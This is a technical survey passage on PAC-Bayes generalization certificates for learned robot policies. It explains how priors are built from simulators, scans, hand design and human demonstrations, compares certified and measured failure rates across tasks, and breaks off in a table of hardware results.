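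### Combining a rough generator with scarce data

A designer with few real environments may still be able to write a program that generates crude imitations of them. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses such a program to construct the prior and keeps all the real environments for the bound.

1. Draw 50 synthetic datasets from the generator, each with 50 environments.
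2. Train one policy on each dataset with evolution strategies, using a fixed random seed so that the dataset fully determines the policy.
3. Give the 50 policies equal prior weight.
4. Run every policy in all N real environments and choose the posterior weights that minimise the bound.

Their theorem is stated in terms of datasets instead of policies. Let A be the training algorithm, Q₀ the distribution over synthetic datasets before anyone looks at the real environments, and Q the distribution chosen afterwards. Drawing a dataset from Q and training on it yields a random policy, whose distribution is A(Q). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N real environments,

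C_D(A(Q)) ≤ ( √(C_S(A(Q)) + R) + √R )², where R = [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√N/δ) ] / 2N.

This is the quadratic bound, except that the divergence is between distributions over datasets. The substitution is valid because passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the divergence between them (the data-processing inequality). Here the function is the training algorithm A, so KL(A(Q)‖A(Q₀)) is at most KL(Q‖Q₀). With 50 equally weighted datasets, the divergence is at most log 50, about 3.9. In practice, the method amounts to using the finite list of policies described earlier, with the policies trained on synthetic data.

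C_S and C_D refer only to real environments, so the bound holds even if the generator is inaccurate. If the generator is badly wrong, the 50 policies will do poorly in the real environments, and the training cost and the bound will both be high.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the drone task. Their "real" environments were also simulated, as tunnels with 23 tilted cylinders that stood in for scarce data. The generator produced the same kind of tunnel with a different number of cylinders, which they varied from 10 to 30. The loss was the share of 12 successive manoeuvres that the drone failed to complete before a collision. They compared the method with Veer and Majumdar's, which uses only real environments. The figures below are for the generator with 30 cylinders.

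| Real environments | Certified cost, with generator | Certified cost, real data alone | Estimated true cost, with generator | Estimated true cost, real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 29.8% | 13.8% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 26.0% | 13.8% | 18.3% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 21.5% | 13.9% | 18.4% |

The gain comes from more data for the bound and from better policies. Veer and Majumdar use 480 environments to train the prior, which leaves 500, 1,000 or 4,000 for the bound. The generator frees those 480 for the bound too. With 980 environments in total, this nearly doubles the bound's data, and the gap between certified and true cost falls from 10.1 percentage points to 7.1. With 4,480, the extra 480 hardly matter, and the gap falls only from 3.1 points to 2.9. The certified cost is still almost five points lower because the policies are better.

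The certified costs generally fell as the generator added cylinders, and they continued to fall past 23, the number at which the generator matches the real distribution exactly. A generator that makes environments harder than the real ones can therefore be more useful for building a prior than one that matches them. A designer who tries six generators and keeps the one with the best bound should, strictly speaking, divide δ by six to account for the choice. This adds log 6, about 1.8, to the numerator of R and would raise the 20.9% in the table by less than one percentage point.

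The first experiment is not a very demanding test, because its generator is wrong about only one number. The second is more demanding because it used hollow cylinders to prepare a robot arm for mugs. With the same 500 mugs that Ren and colleagues used, the certified failure rate was 5.4%, compared with their 7.0%. Their result did not rely on real data alone, however, because their prior came from human demonstrations. The doubt about how many independent shapes the 500 mugs represent also applies here. Agarwal and colleagues name more advanced generative models as a next step.

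### Environments scanned from real places

Since then, roboticists have found easier ways to recreate real places in simulators. Many use *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until rendered views match photographs of the place. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a video of two to five minutes into a scene in which a simulated arm can move objects. Each scene takes less than an hour to produce, with under 20 minutes of human work.

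They wanted to predict how general-purpose manipulation policies compare with one another on real robots. They set up six scenes, each in a real and a simulated version, and ran 50 simulated rollouts per task. The simulated and real scores had an average correlation of 0.9. This is useful for ranking policies, but it does not bound their real failure rates, because a simulator could overestimate every policy's score by the same amount and still rank them perfectly.

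The scenes would not satisfy the assumption behind a PAC-Bayes certificate either, because Jain and colleagues chose them to span varied settings and tasks rather than drawing them at random from a population of places. Fifty rollouts in one kitchen still sample only one kitchen. Even if the six scenes were a random sample and a policy fixed in advance never failed in any of them, the best guarantee at 99% confidence would be that it fails at most 54% of the time. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reconstructs a robot's workspace from a phone scan to test policies on deformable objects. A bound computed in one such workspace would, like the Sodaville certificate, apply to new arrangements in that one place.

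The main obstacle is now how people choose the scenes, not the technology. At 20 minutes of human work each, 500 scenes would take under 170 hours, not counting travel. If someone drew 500 addresses at random from a list of homes and scanned a kitchen in each, those kitchens would be independent draws from a distribution worth having a guarantee about. The guarantee would cover only the kitchens of people who agree to the scan.

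*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the right sampling scheme. It constructs a confidence interval for one finished policy's average score on a real robot. Its theorem requires a large set of real environments, drawn independently from one distribution, and a simulated copy of each. The experimenter runs the policy in all the copies and on hardware in a random subset of the real environments. The estimate is the average simulated score across all the copies plus the average difference, real minus simulated, in that subset. The resulting interval is about the physical robot, unlike a PAC-Bayes certificate computed in simulation.

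Their experiments meet the requirement only approximately, as they acknowledge. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and treated them as the real distribution. The more than 2,100 additional simulated objects came from RoboCasa, a library of simulated household assets, and were not copies of real objects drawn from that distribution. Badithela and colleagues explain that no large collection of real objects paired with 3D models exists. They did remove kinds of RoboCasa objects with no counterpart among the 120. The method saved 20–25% of hardware trials in two experiments but none in a third, where simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated.

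*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same statistical scheme for fine manipulation, with simulated copies made by Gaussian splatting. Its formal setup again assumes independent draws and a random subset for hardware.

A bound computed from scanned scenes describes the robot's performance in the reconstructions. The usual checks on a reconstruction compare its images with photographs or its geometry with a precise scan. *ReVeal* (2026) points out that image similarity may not reflect how a policy perceives the scene, while geometric measures can penalise errors in parts of the room that don't affect the task. Measuring the gap between the simulated and real cost therefore requires hardware runs in some of the real kitchens.

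## Where does the prior come from?

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior that the designer fixes without looking at the environments in the bound. A bad prior can therefore make a certificate too loose to be useful, but it cannot make it false. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, observe that the KL divergence between posterior and prior often dominates the bound, and that keeping it small requires a prior that in effect predicts the posterior. The divergence is not a problem for a list of 50 steering rules with equal prior weights, because it cannot exceed log 50, but it is the main difficulty for a neural network. Roboticists have built priors by hand, from a separate set of environments, and from human demonstrations.

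### Ten numbers or fourteen thousand

Suppose the prior and the posterior are Gaussians with the same variances, and training moves every mean by half a prior standard deviation. Each coordinate then adds ½ × (½)² = 1/8 to the divergence, so d coordinates add d/8. The table applies this to a policy with ten adjustable numbers and to networks of the sizes that Veer and Majumdar trained for a four-legged robot and a drone. The last column uses the training cost of 0.08, 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01 from the earlier worked example.

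| What training adjusts | Coordinates | KL(P‖P₀) | KL inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short code | 10 | 1.25 | 0.124 |
| The walking robot's network | 944 | 118 | 0.28 |
| The drone's network | 13,943 | 1,743 | 0.89 |

All three policies do equally well in training, and every coordinate moves equally far, but the drone's certificate is nearly worthless. The drone's designer would need about 175,000 environments to match the ten-number policy's 12.4%, or a training method that moves each weight by little more than 1% of a prior standard deviation.

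A wider prior does not help. Making its standard deviations ten times larger cuts the KL divergence from each shift a hundredfold, but the posterior is now much narrower than the prior, which adds about 1.8 per weight, or some 25,000 for the drone. The designer could widen the posterior to match, but that would add heavy random noise to every weight, and the policy would probably stop working.

According to *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023), the weights of a deep network end up far from any uninformed prior after only a few passes through the data. Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, had the same problem with controllers of only about 900 parameters, which steer two simulated robots through a narrow valley without a collision.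 With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, their bound on the cost was above 1 for every training set of up to 128 runs, although the cost itself cannot exceed 1. Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-DP*, used a much more recent type of policy and centred the prior on randomly initialised weights. They had to multiply the divergence by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ to stop it from dominating training.

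### Priors designed by hand

The simplest remedy is for the designer to choose the candidates using knowledge of the task. In the obstacle-course example, Majumdar and colleagues compute the vehicle's turn by multiplying the inverse of each of the 20 measured distances by a coefficient and adding the results, so that near obstacles count most. The coefficients are largest in magnitude for rays that point almost straight ahead, decrease linearly in magnitude towards the sides, and have opposite signs on the left and the right. The magnitude at the centre and the angle at which it reaches zero determine all the coefficients. Ten values of the central magnitude and five of the angle give the 50 policies.

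The equal prior weights express no preference, so all the prior knowledge is in the form of the candidates, each of which is a plausible way to avoid an obstacle. A finer grid would loosen the bound only slightly, since doubling the number of candidates raises the largest possible divergence by about 0.7. The limit on grid size is computing time. Ten values for each of ten settings would give ten billion policies, which is too many to run, even though the divergence could not exceed about 23.

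For the version with ten continuous coefficients, the prior is a Gaussian centered on one hand-picked controller, with a standard deviation of 0.1. That controller's coefficients range from about 6 to about 10. Because the prior is so narrow, changing just one coefficient by 1 adds 50 to the divergence, which keeps the posterior very close to the designer's guess.

Majumdar and colleagues also designed a prior for a grasping network, which takes a depth image and returns a wrist angle and an offset from the object's estimated centre of mass. Without further knowledge, the centre of mass is a reasonable place to grasp, so they centred the prior on weights close to zero to keep the offset small. They drew each prior mean at random with a standard deviation of 0.001, because if the means were all exactly zero, identical units would learn the same thing.

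This example shows that a bound can be useful even when a policy has many weights. The trained layers take 25,088 image features as input, so they contain at least that many weights, yet 2,000 objects were enough to certify a failure rate of at most 29.4%. The learned policy failed on 18% of test objects. If its failure rate in training was between 16% and 18%, the certificate implies a divergence of only about 10 to 30, so nearly all the weights must have stayed very close to where they started. It probably helped that another network, already trained on ordinary photographs, extracted the features, which left much less to learn.

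In a toy problem from Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues, a better-informed prior gave a tighter bound for every size of training set. The controller must cancel a disturbance whose average is not exactly known. One prior for the correction is uniform between −5 and 5, which a designer might choose knowing only the range of the disturbance. The other is a Gaussian centred on the right value, 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

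Majumdar and colleagues call their priors fairly simplistic and suggest that later work could build a physics model into the prior or learn the prior from a human expert. Designing a prior by hand works when the designer knows how the policy's parameters affect what the robot does, but hardly anyone can say which weights in an image-processing network correspond to sensible behaviour.

### Priors trained on separate environments

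The designer can instead use data to find the region of good weights, provided the bound uses different data. Veer and Majumdar split their environments and proceed as follows.

1. Set some environments aside for the prior: 480 for the drone and 10 for the walking robot.
2. Start from a Gaussian over the network's weights with mean 0 and variance 4, and use evolution strategies to adjust its means and variances until the average cost on those environments is low. This stage has no penalty for divergence.
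3. Draw m = 50 complete sets of weights from the trained Gaussian. Give each of these 50 policies a prior weight of 1/50.
4. Run all 50 in N fresh environments and choose the posterior weights that minimise the bound.

Step 3 stops the divergence from depending on the number of weights. If the designer kept the Gaussian and continued to adjust it in step 4, small changes in 13,943 coordinates could still add up to a large divergence. With a list of m policies, the divergence is at most log m, which is 3.9 for 50 policies and 6.9 for 1,000. Evolution strategies suit this scheme because they produce a distribution over weights, from which the designer can draw as many policies as needed.

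The drone's policy is still partly designed by hand, because its network only corrects the scores of a fixed filter that gives higher scores to manoeuvres ending where the depth image shows the most open space. Even so, training the drone's prior took about 22 hours on a large cloud machine, compared with about two hours on a desktop computer for the walking robot.

The drawback of a short list is that the last stage can choose among the 50 policies but cannot improve any of them. When Veer and Majumdar raised N from 1,000 to 4,000 environments, the drone's certificate tightened, but its estimated true cost stayed at about 18.4%. The extra environments gave better evidence about the same policies, but more data won't help if none of the 50 can get through a certain kind of gap.

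Splitting also leaves fewer environments for the bound, because those used to train the prior cannot count towards N. In the drone example, the split leaves 1,000 of the 1,480 environments for the bound and limits the divergence to 3.9. An untrained prior would let all 1,480 count, but at the same training cost it would give a better certificate only if the divergence were below about 10. For a network of that size, such a divergence allows an average shift per weight of less than 4% of a prior standard deviation. Splitting is clearly the better choice here, though it might not be for a policy with ten parameters.

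Dziugaite and colleagues proved that splitting the data can be necessary even when the data distribution is known exactly. In their example, a simple classifier learns from 100 data points whose features are mostly noise, and the earliest points influence it most. The best prior chosen without the data is the average of the posteriors over all possible training sets. Its bound is above 1 because noise in the first few points shifts each posterior in a different direction. A prior that uses the first 24 points can account for that shift, and the bound from the other 76 is about 0.15.

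The points used to train the prior can't be used to compute the bound, but the learning algorithm may still use all 100, since the theorem requires only that the prior be independent of the data used to compute the training cost in the bound. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues show that, with the right posterior, splitting the data need not change the final policy. Their posterior multiplies the prior by exp(−λ × average cost), where λ sets how strongly the data count. If the designer divides λ between two stages in proportion to their shares of the data, the exponents add up to the original one, and the second posterior is exactly the one that a single stage would have produced. With this procedure, all their bounds for the two robots in the valley fell below 1, even with as few as four training runs. A bound just below 1 guarantees little, but with the untrained prior the bound was not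 below 1 even with 128 runs.

The share of the data used to learn the prior has to be chosen by trial. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, compared different shares on six datasets and found that the best one may depend on the dataset. A designer who wants to avoid splitting the data can use the method in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018). In this method, an algorithm whose output barely depends on any single data point chooses the prior's mean. The designer can then reuse the same data to compute the bound, but the bound is looser.

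### Priors learned from demonstrations

Ren and colleagues get their prior from human demonstrations. They also reduce the policy space to between five and ten dimensions.

1. A person operates the simulated robot and records successful runs. For mugs, this meant five grasps along the rim in each of 60 environments, about an hour's work. For pushing boxes there were two runs in each of 150 environments, and for indoor navigation two in each of 100.
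2. A *conditional variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks, learns to reproduce the recorded actions. The encoder compresses a recording into a short list of numbers z, the *latent code*. The decoder takes z and the robot's current observation and returns an action.
3. The designer discards the encoder and freezes the decoder's weights. Each value of z now defines a policy, and a standard Gaussian over z is the prior.
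4. In fresh environments, the designer adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each latent number to minimise the bound.

The training loss in step 2 is

reconstruction error + λ · KL( q(z | recording) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where q is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to a recording, N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian, and λ here balances the two terms. Without the second term, the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere, and a code drawn from the standard Gaussian might decode to nonsense. With it, most random codes produce something like what the person did. The untuned prior already grasped 83.3% of new mugs.

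The decoder's weights are the same in the prior and the posterior, so they add nothing to the divergence. The divergence is 3.7 for mugs, about 5.4 for the easier of two pushing tasks and about 7.7 for navigation, all calculated in the same way. Three of the ten latent numbers account for about nine-tenths of the mug figure. Training shifted and narrowed the distributions of those three and left the other seven almost unchanged. The three presumably govern where on the rim the gripper closes, since the tuned policy grasps a given mug in nearly the same place every time.

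The demonstrations do not have to come from the distribution D that the certificate covers, so a person can demonstrate on whatever mugs are available.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argues that bounds using a prior learned from data are tight almost entirely because the prior is already good, so testing the prior on held-out data would give nearly the same bound. The paper is concerned with why image classifiers generalise, and the reason a bound is low doesn't matter to someone who only wants a valid certificate. The argument still raises the question of whether the last stage of training is worthwhile. It clearly is for the mugs, where the prior failed 16.7% of the time and the certified failure rate after tuning was 7.0%. A valid test of the prior alone could not be expected to certify a rate that low. In the pushing and navigation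 tasks, the certified cost was also lower than the prior's measured cost.

### Why varied demonstrations help

The person's demonstrations are deliberately varied, such as five grasps for the same mug or two routes past the same furniture. To test whether this variety matters, Ren and colleagues trained two priors for indoor navigation, a *multi-modal* one with routes through different gaps between the furniture and a *single-modal* one with nearly the same route every time. The two did about equally well before tuning. Afterwards, the multi-modal prior led to a policy that succeeded in 79.9% of test environments, compared with 70.6% for the single-modal prior, and it also trained faster.

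With the single-modal prior, the robot always took a small gap on the left. That had worked in the demonstrations, but in the new environments the gap was sometimes narrower or had another piece of furniture hidden behind it, and the prior offered no other route for tuning to select. With the multi-modal prior, the robot sometimes went right. In the layout the paper illustrates, tuning selected the larger gap on the right and dropped the routes that failed.

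The bound also favours a prior with varied behaviour. If a prior produces some behaviour with probability p, restricting it to that behaviour requires a divergence of log(1/p). This is 2.3 for a route that the prior takes one time in ten, and 6.9 for one that it takes one time in a thousand. Tuning cannot produce a route that no latent code produces. Variety therefore loosens the bound only a little, because removing a bad behaviour requires much less divergence than adding a good one. The experimental support is thin, however, since it consists of one pair of priors on one task in one simulated house.

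Freezing the decoder is also the method's main limitation. If the person never showed a certain manoeuvre, or the decoder failed to learn it, the posterior will probably not contain it. The size of the latent code matters for the same reason. Ren and colleagues found that a shorter code could imitate the demonstrations about as well, but might leave too little room for tuning. They also found that codes with more than 20 numbers were difficult to train.

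Long tasks are harder still. Grasping a mug is a single action, and a push lasts at most about 50 steps, so one code can represent the whole of it. For navigation, the encoder processed only three steps at a time, and the robot then used a single code for a run of up to 100 steps. That code can represent a habit, such as turning left at a chair, but not a plan for crossing the room. Ren and colleagues report that the autoencoder needed a lot of tuning and worked poorly on long sequences of images. They give pouring water as an example of a task it could not handle, because the robot has to pick up a mug, tilt it and put it back. They propose learning a separate distribution of codes for each stage.

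## How low are the certified failure rates?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers certified failure rates for simulated robots ranging from 5.4%, for an arm that grasps mugs, to 29.4%, for an arm that grasps many kinds of object. Several similar-looking certificates from those years instead bound how much of a task the robot leaves undone. All the bounds from those years given here and below hold with 99% confidence.

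### Tasks that end in success or failure

For the vehicle with 50 steering rules, Majumdar and colleagues certified a failure rate of at most 17.8% with 100 training courses, 13.5% with 500, 12.1% with 1,000 and 9.6% with 10,000. On 100,000 new courses, the four resulting mixtures of rules failed between 8.3% and 8.8% of the time. Adding training courses therefore lowered the certified bound a lot but hardly improved the policies.

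A certificate implies an upper limit on the training cost. With 100 courses, a certificate of 17.8% requires a training cost of at most 4.9%, even if the posterior never moved from the prior. The true failure rate of that mixture was 8.7%, so it did much better on its training courses than on new ones. Part of the difference comes from choosing weights to suit those courses, and part may be luck in which courses were drawn. If the training cost had also been 8.7%, the certificate would have been about 23.6% or higher. For 10,000 courses, the same calculation allows a training cost of up to 8.3%, which matches the true rate.

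The certified failure rate also depends on how hard the courses are. In a variant where all the cylinders in a course had the same radius, the certified rate from 10,000 courses was 9.6% when all radii were equally likely and 6.6% when small radii were more common.

Each rate is for a single five-second drive. If the vehicle drives ten new courses in a row and draws a new policy for each, a certified failure rate of 9.6% guarantees only a 36% chance of getting through all ten.

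The version with ten continuous coefficients had a certified failure rate of 22.4% from 100 courses and a true rate of about 7.5%. This is the widest gap in these experiments, and the small sample accounts for most of it. With 100 courses, a failure rate of 7.5% on the training courses would give a certified rate of about 23% even if the posterior were the same as the prior.

Grasping varied objects was harder. Using 2,000 ShapeNet objects, Majumdar and colleagues certified a failure rate of at most 29.4%, and the arm failed on 18.0% of 1,000 test objects. A grasp succeeded if it lifted the object more than 2 cm. To train the network, they tried 750 grasps on each object and recorded the successful one that best tolerated errors in the wrist angle. The surrogate cost was the distance between the network's grasp and the recorded one. It penalises other grasps that would have worked equally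 well, so it may account for some of the failures.

They also trained the same network without the PAC-Bayes penalty, and it failed on about 22.0% of test objects. This suggests that the penalty reduces overfitting as well as providing a certificate. The evidence is modest because they report one trained network of each kind, and each rate, measured on 1,000 objects, has a sampling error of about ±2.5 percentage points.

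The 29.4% bound is also higher than necessary. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the training cost from only 1,000 sampled policies and suspected that a larger sample would tighten the bound. If the training cost was between 16% and 18%, sampling 30,000 policies would have lowered the bound to about 25%.

The mug-grasping arm of Ren and colleagues has a much lower certified failure rate of at most 7.0%, computed from 500 environments. It failed in 8 of 500 test environments (1.6%). The definition of success was stricter than for the ShapeNet objects, because the arm had to lift the mug 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it. But mugs resemble one another far more than ShapeNet objects do, and the prior came from human demonstrations. The doubt about how many independent shapes the 500 environments contain still applies.

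Their indoor navigation robot had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting furniture or a wall, using colour and depth images. The certified failure rate was 27.7% with 500 furniture layouts and 25.9% with 1,000. In 2,000 test layouts, the robots failed 20.9% and 20.1% of the time, respectively. The simulator rendered photorealistic images but did not model the physics of the robot's motion. At each step, the program moved the robot by exactly 20 cm or turned it by 0.2 radians, then checked for collisions. The certificate therefore covers mistakes in choosing a route, but not wheel slip or imprecise turns.

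### Costs that measure degree

Veer and Majumdar's drone certificate bounds the average cost of a flight rather than the crash rate. Each flight lasts up to 12 seconds, and a drone that hits an obstacle after t seconds has a cost of 1 − t/12. A crash after nine seconds therefore has a cost of 25%, and a flight without a crash has a cost of 0. With 4,000 training courses, the certified cost was 21.55%, and the average cost on 5,000 new courses was 18.43%.

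Veer and Majumdar interpret this certificate as a guarantee that the drone will on average get through 78.45% of new obstacle courses. The certificate implies that at most 43% of runs end in a crash during the first six seconds, since each of those runs has a cost of at least 0.5. It does not limit the overall collision rate to 21.55%, because a drone that crashed on every course after 9.5 seconds would still satisfy it.

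The true collision rate must be higher than the average cost, because nearly every crash has a cost below 1. If the risk of a crash were constant throughout the flight, an average cost of 18.43% would mean crashes on about a third of courses.

The cost for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot, is the share of a six-metre course of slopes that it has not covered when the run ends, after at most ten seconds. With 4,000 terrains, the certified cost was 20.73% and the estimated true cost was 17.81%. The robot can fall short without falling over, by walking too slowly or veering off. A robot that covered 4.8 metres on every terrain but never finished would satisfy the certificate.

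Ren and colleagues report success rates for box pushing, but their bound applies to a continuous cost that depends on how far the box's centre of mass ends up from the target region. They do not state how they scaled the distance. With 2,000 environments, the certified cost was 9.6% for the easy task and 19.0% for the hard one, which starts from a wider range of positions. These figures do not bound the probability that the box misses the target.

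The reported success rates for simulated tests are probably also one minus the average cost. For the hard task with 1,000 environments, the certificate and the published posterior imply a training cost of about 13.6%, and the reported test success rate was 86.4%, which matches one minus that cost. A success rate based on counting successful pushes would normally be lower, because a near miss has a low cost but counts as a complete failure. The reported rates for the physical arm are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that they are the fraction of the 15 boxes pushed successfully. If so, the simulated and physical percentages measure different things.

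*Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) also uses a graded cost, the share of a fixed number of manoeuvres that the vehicle fails to complete. A *funnel* is a region around a planned trajectory that the vehicle cannot leave under any disturbance within stated limits. In training, a manoeuvre counts as a success only if its whole funnel avoids every obstacle, so the certificate is meant to hold for every such disturbance. With 4,000 environments, the certified cost was 16.2% for a car in highway traffic and 19.7% for a drone flying among 50 cylinders in wind. The estimated true costs with disturbances were 14.4% and 19.0%.

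The drone's small gap doesn't show that the bound is tight. With 4,000 courses, a certificate of 19.7% requires a training cost of at most 17%, so the drone did at least two points worse in wind than in training. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. More likely, wind changes what the camera sees, which can lead the drone to choose different manoeuvres. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* acknowledges this possibility but treats it as minor, because the funnels keep the drone close to its planned trajectory.

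### The results side by side

The table gives the result for the largest training set in each experiment. All the true costs are estimates from simulated tests.

| Task | Type of cost | N | Certified cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among cylinders, 50 rules | 0-1 | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Driving among cylinders, continuous policies | 0-1 | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| Grasping ShapeNet objects | 0-1 | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
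| Grasping mugs | 0-1 | 500 | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Indoor navigation | 0-1 | 1,000 | 25.9% | 20.1% |
| Drone among cylinders | Graded, by time | 4,000 | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Four-legged robot on slopes | Graded, by distance | 4,000 | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | Graded, by distance | 2,000 | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | Graded, by distance | 2,000 | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| Highway driving with disturbances | Graded, by manoeuvres | 4,000 | 16.2% | 14.4% |
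| Drone in wind | Graded, by manoeuvres | 4,000 | 19.7% | 19.0% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ in difficulty and run length. Even the two 9.6% figures bound different quantities, the probability of a collision for the vehicle and an average scaled distance for the boxes.

### Weak policies or loose bounds?

A certified cost can be high because the policy performs badly or because the bound is loose. The difference between the certified and true costs measures the looseness. The next table gives this difference in percentage points for the experiments that used several training set sizes.

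| N | Vehicle, 50 rules | Drone | Four-legged robot | Pushing, hard | Indoor navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | | | | |
| 500 | 5.1 | | | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 2,000 | | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | |
| 4,000 | | 3.1 | 2.9 | | |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | | | | |

The gap shrinks in every column, while the true costs barely change. For the vehicle, the gap makes up about half of the certified rate at N = 100 but only about a seventh at N = 10,000. It also makes up about a seventh of the certified cost for the drone and the four-legged robot at N = 4,000. Beyond these larger values of N, collecting more environments can lower the certified values by only a few points, so a much better certificate would need a better policy.

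Veer and Majumdar could have narrowed the drone's gap by using the KL inverse. They reported the square-root bound at N = 1,000 and the quadratic bound at N = 4,000. The KL inverse would have lowered the first certificate by about one percentage point and the second by about half a percentage point.

The published posteriors for mugs and indoor navigation allow a finer breakdown. The figures below come from inverting the bound and then adding its terms one at a time, in the order shown. They are approximate, and the mug column does not add up exactly because of rounding.

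| Contribution to the certified failure rate | Mugs, N = 500 | Indoor navigation, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training | 1.6 | 17.3 |
| Allowance for estimating the training cost from sampled policies | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Allowance for the limited number of environments | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| KL divergence from the prior | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Certified failure rate | 7.0 | 25.9 |

In both cases the bound is loose mainly because the number of environments is limited. The KL divergence adds much less, because the policies have only ten parameters. The navigation robot also failed more often in new layouts (20.1%) than in training (17.3%), so part of the bound's margin above the training failure rate was needed.

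Most of the mug certificate is looseness in the bound, so ten times as many environments would lower it to about 3.4% if the training cost and the divergence stayed the same. Without a better policy, the navigation certificate would still be roughly 20% even with an unlimited number of layouts.

Certifying much lower rates would require more data and a nearly perfect policy. With the mug robot's divergence, certifying a 1% failure rate would take about 1,250 training environments with no failures, and certifying 0.1% would take nearly 14,000. A robot that fails on 1.6% of mugs could not be certified at either rate.

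### Certificates published since

The lowest certified failure rate among these studies is 5.4%, which Agarwal and colleagues obtained for mugs in 2021 with a prior trained on hollow cylinders. No lower rate for new environments seems to have appeared since. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, a review from September 2026, cites five works on policies with PAC-Bayes guarantees in unseen environments, and the latest is from 2023.

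More recent PAC-Bayes research on control has mostly bounded quantities other than failure rates. Zitouni and colleagues bound a policy's return, or accumulated reward, on standard simulated walking and running tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, their bound became informative within 100,000 training steps and kept tightening as the policy improved. Because it bounds return in a fixed task, it does not limit how often the robot fails in new surroundings.

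Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, bound the squared error in predicting a policy's return, with 97.5% confidence. They train a simulated walker, freeze its policy, run it for 100 episodes and fit a neural network to predict the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. This bound could be very low even for a bad policy, because a walker that fell over at the same moment in every episode would have a perfectly predictable return.

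Their technique may still be useful for certifying failure rates. It splits the data into T portions and trains a sequence of posteriors, each of which serves as the prior for the next. If L(P) is the expected loss of posterior P, then

L(P_t) = [ L(P_t) − κ·L(P_{t−1}) ] + κ·L(P_{t−1}),

where κ is a number below 1. The method bounds the bracketed difference directly and adds κ times the bound already computed for the previous posterior. When two successive posteriors make similar errors, their difference varies less than either loss does, so it is easier to bound tightly. On a simulated humanoid, six rounds gave bounds about as tight as the non-recursive methods achieved with twice as much data.

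A robot designer could in principle treat batches of training environments in the same way. Environments used to train an early prior would then still contribute to the final certificate, unlike the 480 that Veer and Majumdar set aside for the drone. The possible gain is largest where looseness makes up most of the certified failure rate, as it does for the mugs.

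## Do the certified rates hold on real robots?

The certificates described so far come from simulated rollouts, so they bound a robot's average cost in simulation. A hardware trial therefore cannot confirm or refute the theorem. It tests a separate claim, that the robot fails about as often in reality as it does in the simulator. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score on the real system, by the same measure. In terms of failures,

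real failure rate = simulated failure rate + sim-to-real gap.

The certificate limits only the first term on the right, but looseness in the bound can offset part of the gap. The mug-grasping arm failed on 1.6% of simulated test mugs and had a certified failure rate of 7.0%, so it could fail 5.4 percentage points more often on hardware and still meet the certified rate.

The earliest hardware evidence comes from three experiments, which predate the trials of drones in wind and of a quadruped in real rooms.

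### The drone

Majumdar and colleagues used a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off vertically and then flies forward like a small plane. They wrote 100 steering rules of the same form as the simulated vehicle's and used 1,000 simulated courses to choose the posterior weights. The certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights among large cylinders in a netted area 7 metres wide and 18 metres long. A flight counted as a success if the drone flew for five seconds at 2 metres per second without hitting the cylinders or the net, then landed safely.

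The Swing has no sensor that can detect obstacles, so the researchers tracked the drone and the cylinders with motion capture and used their positions to compute what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured. The steering rules therefore received much cleaner readings than a real depth camera would provide. The flights did not test perception, which Da and colleagues count among the main causes of the sim-to-real gap because simulated observations are usually complete and free of noise.

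The real flights tested the model of the drone's motion. Majumdar and colleagues held the height and pitch constant and fitted two numbers to flight data, one for how far a command turns the drone and one for how quickly it responds. Real flights involve delays and air currents that this model leaves out, but the result suggests that the model was good enough for one netted area at one speed.

### Mugs and boxes

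Ren and colleagues tested real perception by transferring their policies, trained in simulation, to a Franka Panda arm with a depth camera, without further training. The arm tried to grasp each of 25 mugs three times, with a new starting pose and a new draw from the posterior each time. It also pushed each of 15 boxes three times in both pushing tasks. The table gives success rates for the policies used on hardware.

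| Task | Certified | Simulated tests | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 93.0% | 98.4% | 25, 25 and 24 out of 25 |
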